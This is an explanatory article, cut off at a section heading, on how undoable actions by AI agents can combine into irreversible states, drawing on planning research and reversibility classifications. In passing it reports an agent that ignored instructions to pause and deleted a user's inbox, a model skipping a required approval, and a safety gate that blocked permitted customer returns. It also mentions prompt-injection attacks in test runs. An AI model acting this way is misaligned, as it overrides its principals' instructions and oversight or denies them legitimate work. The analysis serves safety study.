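# How Individually Reversible Steps by AI Agents Add Up to Irreversible States

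## What it means to undo an action, a run and its consequences

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work step by step on a task someone has given it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents built on the company's models, lists running code, calling outside software services and sending messages to other agents as typical actions. While a chatbot can answer a question about a price list, an agent can open the list, correct forty rows, save the file and write to the sales team about it.

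Steps such as editing a file or sending a message are usually easy to undo right after the agent takes them. The file has a version history, and the message may still be in the outbox. But an agent may take thousands of such steps over a month-long task, while colleagues, customers and other programs keep using what it has changed. Whether anyone can still undo the whole month's work at the end depends partly on what "undo" means, and people use the word in several different senses.

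### Actions, runs and state

Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes the simplest agent as working in turns. In each turn it receives a request, decides on an action, carries it out and responds. An action is one use of a tool. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from faults, separates two easily confused results of an action, namely what the tool sends back to the agent and the change the tool makes outside the agent.

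*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) works through an example in which an agent asks a database to change an invoice from "pending" to "paid". The agent receives a short reply reporting success. The invoice stays marked as paid after the agent's turn ends and the program that made the change shuts down. The reply may also trigger further work, such as reconciling the books. An unbroken series of success messages therefore shows that each part of the software worked, but not what has lastingly changed.

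A run, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and the states they lead to. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide to agents that sleep most of the time and wake up when something needs doing, uses "run" more narrowly, for a single stretch of work between two sleeps. By that definition, an agent that wakes forty times in a month has made forty runs instead of one. The wider definition is more useful for thinking about undoing, since a mistake from the third waking can still be in the records at the fortieth.

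State is harder to define. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides it into two layers. The first is the agent's context, the text the model works from, which can be rolled back just by cutting off the end of the text. The second is the outside world as the agent's actions have changed it, which can be rolled back only partly. For example, deleting the record of a sent email from the agent's context does not recall the email.

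For judging an undo, "state" means everything about the affected systems and people that matters to whether things are back as they were. If a warehouse clerk has memorized new product codes, that knowledge is part of the state. Somebody has to decide what matters, and the decision affects whether the undo counts as successful, because "exactly as before" always means the same in the respects that person chose. When Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested whether undo commands restored a small database, they compared its rows and table definitions and ignored the layout of the file on disk.

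### Restoring, compensating and stopping

Restoration means returning exactly to an earlier state. For example, an agent rewrites a page of a private document, and the owner dislikes the result and puts back yesterday's saved version. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The person or program doing the restoring must already have the power to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A log of changes can meet the first condition without meeting the other two, so a vendor's log does not by itself prove that its agent's work is reversible.

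*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that saves checkpoints, or stored states it can return to. When an attempt goes wrong, the system restores the agent's context and working environment together, and keeps some memory of what failed. It restores only the state it controls, so a message sent outside the system before the rewind stays sent.

Compensation is a further action that leads to an acceptable state without restoring the earlier one. For example, an agent books a train for the wrong day and then cancels the booking for a fee. The traveller again has no ticket but has lost the fee. The idea comes from database research in the 1980s, where designers split a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, and paired each with an action to counter it. If one of the shorter transactions fails, the system runs the countering actions for all the completed ones in reverse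 order.

*AtomicFaaS* (2026), a design that moves this job into the cloud platform that runs the software, acknowledges several weaknesses of compensation. Other services can see the original effect until the compensation runs, and some effects have no compensation. At best, the result is equivalent in meaning to the old state, and there is no guarantee that the compensating action is itself correct.

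The difference between restoration and compensation is sometimes too small to matter to most owners. Waghmare and Sufi created a database table with automatic numbering, then deleted it, and found that the database had kept a small, empty table of its own for the numbering.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary screen applications, likewise treats a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. *AtomicFaaS* uses a sent email as its example of an action that is not compensable, and Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The disagreement is about whether the state after a correction is good enough,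 which surely depends on the email. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time but does very little when a salary list has gone to the wrong address.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* on Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team and had set an agent to work on her email. The agent had behaved well for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, it ignored her instructions to pause and ask for confirmation and deleted everything, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Stopping an agent prevents further deletions, but the emails it has already deleted can be recovered only if someone kept a copy.

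One incident can call for all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, tested coding agents on tasks that changed while the agent was working. In one case the order to cancel arrived after the agent's work had affected something outside the workspace, so the agent had to obey the cancellation, compensate for the outside effect and leave its files in order. The tool's record confirmed that the compensation had succeeded, but the agent still failed the checks on its own workspace.

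Builders of agents say little in public about whether their systems can undo an action, a run or its consequences. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents. They found that 40 clearly described how the agent's tools worked and 2 clearly described recovery. Undisclosed recovery features may well exist. Still, an operator who reads that a product "supports rollback" should ask what it rolls back. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a rollback can restore a code repository while a message the agent sent stays public.

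### From single actions to the whole run

Undoing an action also differs from undoing its consequences. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe a sender who makes an offer to a supplier and later withdraws it. The withdrawal succeeds, but the supplier has already acted on the offer, and the agent has no command that can undo that. An outside effect is a consequence like this one, beyond the systems the operator can restore.

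The other example is a trip with a budget of 1,500 euros. An agent books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Each booking is correct on its own, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with the non-refundable flight. A careful operator could have caught this irreversible step by looking at the flight alone. It would be more troubling if a run became irreversible without containing any such step.

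*Per-action recoverability* means that, when the agent takes each action, somebody can undo it. *Run-level recoverability* means that somebody can still return from the run's current state to an acceptable earlier one with acceptable effort and expense. The question is whether a run has the second property whenever all its actions have the first.

Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent that has only read things and taken exactly reversible actions can adapt to any change of plan with almost no extra work, because it has done nothing irreversible. That holds as long as every reverse action still works when it is needed and takes about as much work as it did at first. Their scheme classifies each action by its kind. Creating a file, for instance, counts as reversible because deleting the file reverses it. But that label may no longer be true a month later, after other people have started using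 the file.

Anthropic had its model Claude assess 998,481 tool calls from agents built on its models, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. But the study had to assess each call in isolation and could not reconstruct how calls combine into longer sequences, so the figure does not show whether a run made up entirely of the other 99.2% could be undone.

### The wholesaler's catalogue

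A fictional example makes the question concrete. A wholesaler sells 2,000 products and has an agent manage the catalogue.

On day 1 the agent replaces all 2,000 product codes and saves a table that pairs each old code with its new one. Anyone can use the table to restore the old codes within minutes. By day 9 three other programs read the new codes, and each can easily be switched back by changing a setting. By day 15 twelve suppliers print the new codes on their labels, and they too can switch back. On day 31 the saved table expires.

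Every step looked reversible when somebody took it. The undo window for the agent's first action was the thirty days during which it could be reversed from the saved table, which seemed generous on day 1. The table's expiry was hardly a step at all, since it followed from a storage limit that had applied from the start. Each of the three programs is a dependency because it used the result of an earlier action, and the labels already on boxes in other companies' warehouses are an outside effect. If the wholesaler wants the old codes back on day 32, nobody can identify when restoring them became difficult. A reviewer who had approved each step on its merits would have had no obvious reason to object to any of them.

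### Why the question has become practical

Agents used to finish before much could build on their work. In early 2026, a typical turn of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and only around one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. By November, Prakash was describing agents whose tasks take days or weeks. He means elapsed time rather than uninterrupted work, and elapsed time is what matters for undoing an agent's actions, because other work can build on them in the meantime.

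His example is an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. The agent acts only briefly between these long waits, during which the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or fail to answer. Other people also start relying on what the agent has done so far while it waits.

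Durable execution, the remedy Prakash discusses, records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts, skips the steps it has completed and continues from where it left off. These records may not be enough to undo the steps, because that requires knowing what was there before each one, which the records may not include.

Always-on agents make the problem harder because their runs have no end point, so someone has to check whether a run is still recoverable while it is in progress.

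A long run by many agents can still be easier to undo than a much smaller one like that of the wholesaler's agent. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent worked in a sealed environment without internet access and shared its results through a code repository and a database that belonged to the experiment. The operators could have undone the run by deleting all of this, though they would not have recovered the money spent on computing.

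To keep a run like the wholesaler's recoverable, the operator therefore has to classify each action, before it runs, by how far anyone can reverse it. After an action has run, the operator has to track what other programs and people build on it and keep the records needed to go back. The operator can then estimate how much work and money going back would take at that moment, and how much later work would be lost. That estimate helps set limits on how far the agent may go before it saves its state, pauses or asks. If something goes wrong, somebody has to carry out the undo without destroying the good work done since. The operator also has to judge at intervals whether the deployment as a whole is still what the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls low-stakes, a setting in which no small number of an AI's decisions matters much.

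## Does a run of undoable actions stay undoable?

A short proof suggests that it does. Suppose an agent starts in state s₀ and takes n actions, a₁ to aₙ. The first action leads to state s₁, the next to s₂, and the last to sₙ. Suppose also that every action aᵢ has an inverse bᵢ, which leads from sᵢ back to sᵢ₋₁ and may itself consist of several actions. Then:

1. The run ends in sₙ, and from there bₙ leads to sₙ₋₁.
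2. From sₙ₋₁, the inverse bₙ₋₁ leads to sₙ₋₂, and each further inverse starts where the previous one finished.
3. The last inverse, b₁, leads from s₁ to s₀, so the system is back where it started.

Someone undoing a run of actions has to start with the newest. If an agent renames a file from "draft" to "final" and later from "final" to "archive", someone who tries to undo the first rename first will look for a file named "final" and won't find one.

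Daum, Torralba and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*. Their proof is for automated planning, the branch of AI that describes the world as a set of facts and each action as a rule with conditions and effects. In such a model, every action is undoable if and only if there is a way back to the starting state from every state the actions can lead to. The other half of the proof is that anyone who can always get back to the start can undo a single action by returning there and repeating the steps that came before it.

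Zhai and colleagues use similar reasoning to claim that an agent that has taken only reversible actions can take on any new instruction with almost no loss. They define an action as reversible if another action can then return the world to exactly how it was. If an agent's actions lack this property, a better planner or model would not help, because the agent has already changed the world in ways it can't undo.

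"Any new instruction" is a little too strong even if every inverse works. Zhai and colleagues exclude the time and computing the agent has used from their definition of state, since nobody can get these back. Suppose an agent spends three weeks on reversible work in the wrong direction, and the client then moves the deadline to tomorrow. The agent can undo all of that work, but it still has only one day to finish. Their rollback procedure, as printed, also runs the inverses oldest first, which would fail on the renamed file.

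### What the proof depends on

The proof is valid, so if somebody cannot undo a real run of "undoable" actions, one of the proof's premises must have been false. The proof relies mainly on the premise that bᵢ leads from sᵢ back to sᵢ₋₁. In practice, this holds only if the inverse is exact and still works when somebody runs it, nobody else has changed anything in the meantime, somebody knows what the earlier state was, and no undo window has closed. The operator also has to accept the total time, effort and money needed to undo the run, which the proof ignores.

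An example from *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) helps explain the first two. A truck drives from A to B on a one-way road, and the only way back is through C. If trucks may enter only free locations, the truck can return only while C is free, which the driver had no reason to check before leaving A. Suppose the agent later parks a second truck at C. The first truck can still return, because the agent undoes its newest action first, which moves the second truck out of the way. But the proof doesn't cover actions by anyone else. If another company parks a truck at C, nothing in the agent's list of inverses will move it.

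An inverse can also be exact in some situations but not others. Waghmare and Sufi tested Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files. Their registry of tools listed a "soft reset" as the inverse of a commit, which saves a new version. When they made a commit in the middle of merging two lines of work, the reset did not fully restore the unfinished merge, though some other procedure might have. This matters more in a long run of actions than for a single action, because the next inverse then starts from a state slightly different from the one it was made for.

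Some inexactness is harmless, though. Daum and colleagues call an action rectifiable if further actions can reach a state where everything that was true before is true again, perhaps with some extra facts. For example, rewinding a film moves the tape counter off zero. Resetting the counter returns it to zero, and the film being rewound is an extra fact. In their models an extra fact never prevents an action, so a run of rectifiable actions is itself rectifiable. In real systems, an extra fact can prevent an action. If an undo leaves a duplicate product record in a catalogue, the database may not allow the original to be recreated under the same code.

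Closed undo windows are consistent with the proof, because a window closing is itself an irreversible step. The wholesaler's agent had taken no irreversible action, but the wholesaler lost its easy way back to the old product codes when the saved table expired on day 31. The table was part of the state, so its expiry changed the state, and that change had no inverse. The list of the agent's actions omits this step because the agent did not take it.

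Zhai and colleagues say only that each exact inverse "typically" takes few resources. Ten thousand inverses that take a minute each still add up to almost seven days of continuous work. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) points out that even a single action may be reversible in principle but not within an acceptable budget.

### Two copies of one file

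A run can also fail without any outsider, expiry date or excessive cost, simply because somebody judged an action in the wrong state.

Suppose the wholesaler keeps the table of old and new product codes in two places, on the catalogue server and on a shared drive, and asks the agent to free up some space. The agent proposes to delete both copies. Each deletion is undoable on its own, because anyone can copy the table back from the other location. A reviewer who looks at the two proposals before either deletion happens can therefore truthfully approve both as undoable, but once the agent has carried out both, there is no copy left to restore the table from.

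This does not contradict the proof. If the agent deletes the server copy first, the proof requires a way to undo the drive deletion when no copy exists. The reviewer found only a way to undo it while the server copy exists, and by then the server copy is gone. Judging each deletion in the state in which it happens would have caught the error. Here, that means checking the list of files once more after the server deletion, when only the drive copy remains and could not be recreated if deleted.

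A label assigned to a tool in advance cannot show when a run of reversible actions becomes irreversible. Zhai and colleagues use such labels to compute, before the agent starts, what share of the available tools is reversible. One of their examples of an irreversible action is deleting unique data without a backup. But whether data are unique depends on what the agent has already deleted. Deleting a file can be undone while another copy exists, but not when it is the last copy, so no single label fits "delete file".

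The mistake could occur in real safety software. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a way to undo each proposed action and blocks the action if it finds none. The gate rebuilds its representation of the current state every turn, so it should assess the two deletions correctly if the agent proposes them in separate turns. But when the agent proposes several actions at once, the gate checks them all against the state before the first action, without simulating the states in between. Each deletion could then pass because the other copy still exists in that state.

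The gate gives a sequence the score of its weakest step. This is sensible for a single irreversible step, which brings the whole score down to zero, but it ignores the sequence's length. The scores reflect the confidence of the person who wrote the rules and are not probabilities. If they were independent probabilities that each inverse works, a sequence of twenty steps at 0.95 would have only about a 36% chance of a complete undo. The gate would still score it 0.95 and let it through, because the threshold is 0.80.

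### What planning researchers mean by "reversible"

Planning researchers studied this problem long before agents ran on language models. Eiter, Erdem and Faber, in *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, imagine a shopping agent that takes the wrong, more expensive milk from the shelf and discovers at the till that it can't pay. They wanted such an agent to return to the point where things went wrong and resume its original plan from there.

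For this they defined a reverse plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the state after an action back to the state before it. A reverse plan can also cover several actions at once, and it may be conditional, meaning that it works only if some fact holds in the current state. Their procedure assembles the undo of a whole run from a library of reverse plans. It starts with the newest action, looks for a reverse plan whose condition holds, works out the resulting state, and continues backward from there. If it finds no suitable plan, it reports failure. It would fail immediately on the wholesaler's two deletions, because the reverse plan for deleting the drive copy requires a server copy that no longer exists.

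Reversing actions needs a theory separate from ordinary planning because the state to return to is in general unknown, according to *On Reversing Actions* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2007). Ordinary planning software gets a description of the goal and finds a sequence of actions that leads to it. Someone who prepares an undo in advance cannot know exactly what state the agent will be in when it acts, so whichever state the agent was in, the reverse plan has to lead back to it.

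This makes the problem very hard for a computer. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) shows that checking for reverse plans of moderate length is harder than finding ordinary plans of moderate length. With no limit on length, it is at least as hard as planning in general, for which every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Uncertain outcomes add to the difficulty. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues) distinguishes actions after which a return is possible from those after which it is guaranteed, and checking for a guarantee provably takes exponential time in the worst case. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues) proves that no program can answer every case in the most general setting, where actions are templates that apply to any set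 of objects and the condition on the starting state can be any logical formula.

These are worst cases, and many practical cases are easy. Eiter and colleagues suggest building the library of reverse plans ahead of time, so that an undo can be assembled quickly. Still, an operator should probably not count on an agent finding a way back after something has gone wrong. Recording the earlier state at least gives the agent a known goal, which reduces the problem to ordinary planning. Also saving a working inverse for each action removes the need to search for a plan.

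"Reversible" has several meanings in the same literature, and they are easily confused. Daum and colleagues call an action undoable in a particular state if, after it is taken there, some sequence of actions leads back to that state. They call it undoable, without qualification, if this holds in every state the system can reach, and universally undoable if it holds in every state in which the action can run, including impossible ones. One of their examples is a cup that is both in someone's hand and on the table. They test for universal undoability because testing only the reachable states would require knowing which states those are. Nobody has a list of the reachable states for a real business.

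An action can be reversible even if the way to undo it depends on the state it started from. Morak and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, introduce the term uniform reversibility for the case in which one fixed reverse plan works for every starting state. Loading a package onto a truck is uniformly reversible, since unloading it at the same place always reverses it. Switching off a satellite's instrument can always be reversed, but not uniformly. Switching it on again loses the calibration, so the satellite has to turn towards a calibration target and then back to its original direction, and no single list of commands works for every direction.

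### Overwriting a value merges different pasts

The satellite's controllers can at least look up which way it is pointing, because switching off the instrument did not change that. If the action had replaced a value, they could not look up the old one. Daum and colleagues call facts "overwritten variables" when an action sets them without first requiring a particular value.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent marks 300 products as discontinued, 40 of which were already marked. Afterwards all 300 look the same. Removing every mark puts the 40 discontinued products back on sale, while keeping every mark leaves the other 260 wrongly discontinued. Zhai and colleagues give setting and unsetting a flag as an example of an exactly reversible pair, but the pair fails their own definition when the flag was already set, because setting it changes nothing but unsetting it clears the original flag.

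If two possible pasts differ only in the value an action overwrites, the action leads from both to the same present. Any fixed sequence of actions with predictable effects leads from that present to a single state, so it can restore at most one of the two pasts. Morak and colleagues use this argument in their paper on lifted planning. Med and colleagues describe the same problem for an undo policy that chooses each step based only on the current state. Once two histories have led to the same state, such a policy has no information about which one to restore.

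Yet the action is still undoable in the sense of Daum and colleagues, because there is a way back to each possible earlier state. If the product was on sale before, somebody can remove the mark, and if it was already discontinued, they can leave the mark alone. But they don't know which was the case. Two engineers could therefore disagree about whether marking a product is reversible and both be right by their own definitions.

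An agent can avoid the problem by checking a value before changing it. If an action changes a product from "on sale" to "discontinued" and refuses to run on any other value, the earlier value must have been "on sale". Chrpa and colleagues prove a similar general rule for actions that change only what they have first checked. Such an action has one fixed reverse plan for all states if and only if there is a reverse plan that uses only the facts in the action's own conditions. The agent can also save the old value before overwriting it. The saved value becomes part of the state, so the two pasts no longer lead to the same state.

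A longer sequence can be easier to undo than one of the actions in it. In an example from Eiter and colleagues, the action "carry" specifies only where a block should end up, so someone who sees only the result of a single carry can't tell where the block came from. The action "throw" also specifies where the block starts. If a sequence of moves of the same block begins with a throw, one carry back to the starting place undoes the whole sequence, even if it has four moves.

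An administrator with a complete record of the old settings may still have no command to restore them. Daum and colleagues mention cloud computing, where resizing a machine or adding a copy of a database often requires stopping and restarting a server. The restart may overwrite properties that the administrator cannot set again through the provider's interface.

### Which meaning makes the inference valid

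The table compares the possible meanings. Here, every change since the start counts as a step in the run, including a colleague's edit or the expiry of a backup.

| What "reversible" means for each action | Does it follow that the run is undoable? | What somebody must know to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| People can usually undo actions of this kind | No | |
| There would be a way back if the agent took the action at the start of the run | No, since both deletions of the table pass | |
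| There is a way back from the result of the action in the state where the agent actually takes it | Yes | The actions taken and any values they overwrote |
| There is a way back whichever reachable state the agent takes it in | Yes | The actions taken and any values they overwrote |
| One fixed plan leads back, whatever state the agent takes it in | Yes | Only the actions taken and their order |

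Zhai and colleagues define "reversible" in the strongest of these senses, and under that definition their claim about absorbing new instructions largely holds, apart from lost time and many small losses that add up. But the examples behind their labels do not always meet the definition, so a run may be impossible to undo even if every tool in it is labeled "reversible".

For a long run, the most useful standard is probably that each action can be undone in the state where the agent takes it. This is weaker than requiring that each action can be undone in every reachable state, and an operator can check it without knowing every state the business might get into. But a person or program has to check the current state just before each action, for example to see whether another copy of a file still exists before the agent deletes it.

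## Judging each action before it runs

An operator who checks the state before each action also needs categories for the action. "Reversible" and "irreversible" are too coarse, because neither fits a booking that the agent can cancel for a small fee or a change that only an administrator can reverse.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. The table applies them to the wholesaler's catalogue agent.

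| Class | What puts an action in it | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | It changes nothing outside the agent | Reading the list of suppliers | Act |
| R1, restorable | It meets all three conditions for exact restoration | Replacing the codes in an internal catalogue after saving the old ones | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ordering labels from a printer that accepts cancellations for a fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
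| R3, hard to recover | Going back takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to the catalogue | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending confidential purchase prices to a supplier | Never act without a person's authorization |

R1 has the same three conditions given earlier for restoration: a full record, the power to write it back, and no outside observer. The power to write it back depends on who is acting, so the same change is restorable for an agent with lasting permission to edit the catalogue but not for one whose permission ends with the task. If the new codes appear on a public website, the change stops being restorable when the first customer sees them.

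An action with several effects gets the highest class that any of those effects requires, and a call that no rule covers counts as R4. The classification also assumes that the tool does what the agent asked, so it doesn't account for bugs.

The same tool can fall into different classes depending on the arguments the agent gives it, such as a file name or command. Arguments can look safer than they are. A database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it may call a function that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi therefore lower the class only when a call matches a narrowly defined safe form, not merely because it contains no dangerous words.

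An operator can also lower an action's class by preparing for it. The paper's registry lists the tool that runs database updates as R4, because each update is final by the time the tool reports back. In testing, a rollback command sent after the update had nothing left to undo, but when the old values had been saved first, a second update restored them. Under the paper's rules, a backup can make an action R1 only if the operator's system confirms the backup before the call. No backup lowers the class of a disclosure, because restoring a file does not change the fact that someone has read it.

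### Fixed classes and searching for a way back

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes (idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible) that correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4. They have no class for an action that only an administrator or an outside process can reverse, so anyone using the scheme has to label it compensable or irreversible. They also define "reversible" without regard to whether an outsider has seen the change.

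Zhai and colleagues call the harmless class of actions "idempotent", meaning that they change nothing, as when an agent reads a file. The name is risky because in computing the word usually means that doing something twice has the same result as doing it once. Deleting a file and overwriting a price with a fixed value are both idempotent in that sense. An operator who imported "idempotent" labels from another system could therefore treat deletions as harmless.

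POLAR, the gate from Kang and colleagues, checks whether each proposed action can be undone. For every tool that changes something, a person specifies in advance which other tool reverses it, under what condition, and what is lost. An action with an exact inverse can score up to 1, as can one whose inverse works only within some limit, if the current state is within that limit. An action that can only be compensated for scores less, depending on how much is lost. Actions that permanently use something up or have an effect outside the system score 0.

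The gate blocks everything that scores below 0.80, so what it allows depends heavily on how its builders score a loss. About a third of the 979 undo plans it accepted relied on compensation, with scores of 0.81 or 0.855. A threshold of 0.90 would have rejected all of those compensation plans. The gate also never runs the inverse it finds, so it accepts plans without testing whether recovery would work.

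Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the retailer, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because they had outside effects, even though customers may be entitled to request them.

Much of the gain at the airline may come from refusing changes more often, and little from the search for an inverse. In a separate test with one model, the full gate raised the score by 0.080. A version that accepted only exact inverses raised it by 0.087, although it refused nearly every change because the airline's tools had no exact inverses. The task score does not measure how much harm the gate prevented.

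### How far different labels agree

Many tools already come with labels. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. It lets a tool's maker attach four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with anything outside its own system. Without hints, the agent's software should assume the worst on all four. The hints are not guarantees, because a maker can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

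Waghmare and Sufi compared such hints with their own registry, which covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents). They drafted the registry with AI assistance and still describe its labels as drafts. After translating the hints into their classes, they could compare 481 tools. The two labels differed for 118 of these, about a quarter. The hint's class was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33.

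Part of the gap comes from the translation. No combination of the four hints means "compensable", so the labels had to differ for all 13 comparable tools in R2. More worryingly, ten tools were read-only according to their hints but R4 in the registry, so software that relied on the hints would let an agent use them without asking. Somebody would have to examine each tool to find out which label is right.

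Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for 6. This was a weak test of agreement, because he co-wrote the paper and, for 139 of the tools, approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. The sample also included every tool in R1 and R2, so the match rate of about half does not apply to the whole registry.

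Most of the disagreements were in the middle of the scale. For tools at the two ends, R0 and R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, but only 17 of 80 did in the three classes between them. The registry listed 31 tools as restorable, meaning tools that an agent could use to change things without asking first. Sufi left one of them in that class and raised the other 30.

Much of the disagreement was about which effects to count. For example, editing a shared document may automatically notify its readers. The registry's convention is to ignore such side effects and judge the edit alone, but a reviewer who counts the notification has to choose a higher class. Reviewers can therefore label a tool differently even if they agree on everything it does. An operator should write down which observers and side effects count before anyone assigns labels.

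### The same tool in different states

Better labels would still not be enough, because whether a call can be undone can depend on the state in which it runs. Waghmare and Sufi showed this by running actions and then trying to undo them.

Their registry labels a Git commit R1. After an ordinary commit, a soft reset restored everything they measured. After a commit in the middle of a merge, it restored everything except the markers Git uses to detect that a merge is in progress. A more accurate label would be "restorable unless a merge is pending", and a program can check for a pending merge before the commit.

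The registry lists creating a table in SQLite, a small database program, as compensable because deleting the table can leave a numbering table behind. Deleting a table without automatic numbering left nothing behind. This difference comes from the arguments used to create the table, but the database's state probably matters too. If the database already had a numbering table, deleting the new table would presumably leave nothing extra behind.

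The largest differences came from closing a browser tab that contained an unfinished draft. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but the box came back empty in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting. If the page had saved every change on the user's computer, the full text came back in all three, even when the researchers opened the address again instead of reopening the closed tab.

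The registry labels closing a tab R3, and Sufi rated closing the browser R4, but in several of these tests the draft came back unchanged. Classifying "close tab" therefore requires knowing what is in the tab and how the page stores it. The results do not show that Safari is generally worse at recovering drafts, because the browsers also differed in their settings and in how the researchers controlled them.

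Some coding agents already use a check of this kind. The command "git reset --hard" can discard uncommitted changes, but it does little damage if there are none. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the automated reviewer in the company's coding agent receives the repository's current status before it judges such a command.

Sometimes the relevant state is a permission. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested agents on a task that required a board to approve a change to a company's computer systems before the agent went ahead. The tool for updating the change request was correctly labelled reversible, because anyone could set the field back, but doing so would not create the approval the agent had failed to get.

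Whether this counts as "irreversible" is debatable, since every record might return to its old value, leaving only a broken rule. Either way, the same call is routine with the board's approval and a serious breach without it, so a label on the tool cannot distinguish the two. Testing the agent beforehand is also a poor substitute for checking each call. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model Khurdi tested, skipped the approval in 5 of 32 runs, so a single trial would have missed the problem 84% of the time.

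The agent's earlier actions in the run can matter too. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that tracks whether an agent has read any data. Once the agent has, the guard treats every call that could send data outside as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination.

They applied this guard to 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the calls at which it would have asked for approval. In 949 of the runs, the test included malicious instructions for the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action that carried it out. The guard would have asked for approval at all 29 actions, while a simple rule of asking before every call that changes something would have asked at 18.

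All 11 additional cases depended on treating a web page visit as a way to send data out, which is possible because the address can contain data. When the researchers treated these visits as ordinary reading, the guard did no better than the simple rule.

The extra coverage added few requests for approval. Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. But both totals are high. Of the 770 runs without an attack that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request under the guard. The replay cannot show whether people would have refused the harmful actions when asked.

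### How many actions are irreversible

If irreversible actions were rare enough, an operator could ask a person about each one and ignore the rest. Anthropic estimated in its study of agents that 0.8% of actions appear irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example. This is still the best available figure. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and there seems to be no newer measurement.

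The share of an agent's tools that are irreversible differs from the share of its actions that are. In the registry of Waghmare and Sufi, 115 of 536 tools (21%) are R4, but an agent may use such a tool once in a thousand steps or in every second one. Zhai and colleagues overlook this when they estimate the number of costly actions in a run from the share of costly tools. Their formula works only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often.

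The 0.8% may also have changed since. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where agents make many small edits to files. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates the use of 177,436 publicly available agent tools from their downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Many of those changes are easily undone file edits, so the irreversible share may not have risen as fast.

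Even 0.8% adds up over a long run. Suppose each action has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others:

1. The chance that a given action is not irreversible is 0.992.
2. The chance that none of 200 actions is irreversible is 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 0.20.
3. The chance of at least one irreversible action is therefore about 80%, and the average number is 1.6.

The chance passes 50% at the 87th action. The result is sensitive to the estimate. If the true share were 0.4%, the chance over 200 actions would be 55%, and if it were 1.6%, the chance would be 96%.

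Independence is probably the weaker assumption. An agent that answers customers sends many emails, while one that tidies up code may send none. In an extreme case, 16% of the actions in one run out of twenty might be irreversible, and none in the other nineteen. If all runs are equally long, the overall share is still 0.8%, but only about 5% of 200-action runs contain an irreversible action. Operators should therefore count the irreversible actions in their own runs before relying on the 80% figure.

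An email that gives a customer the correct delivery date is irreversible but harmless, so the 80% does not mean that four runs in five go wrong.

The remaining 20% of runs may not be recoverable either, because actions from the other 99.2% can do damage in combination. Checking the state before each deletion would have saved one of the two copies of the wholesaler's code table, but would not have helped with the new product codes. Replacing the codes counted as restorable under any of these schemes, and it became difficult to reverse only because of what others did afterwards.

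## Tracking what later work depends on

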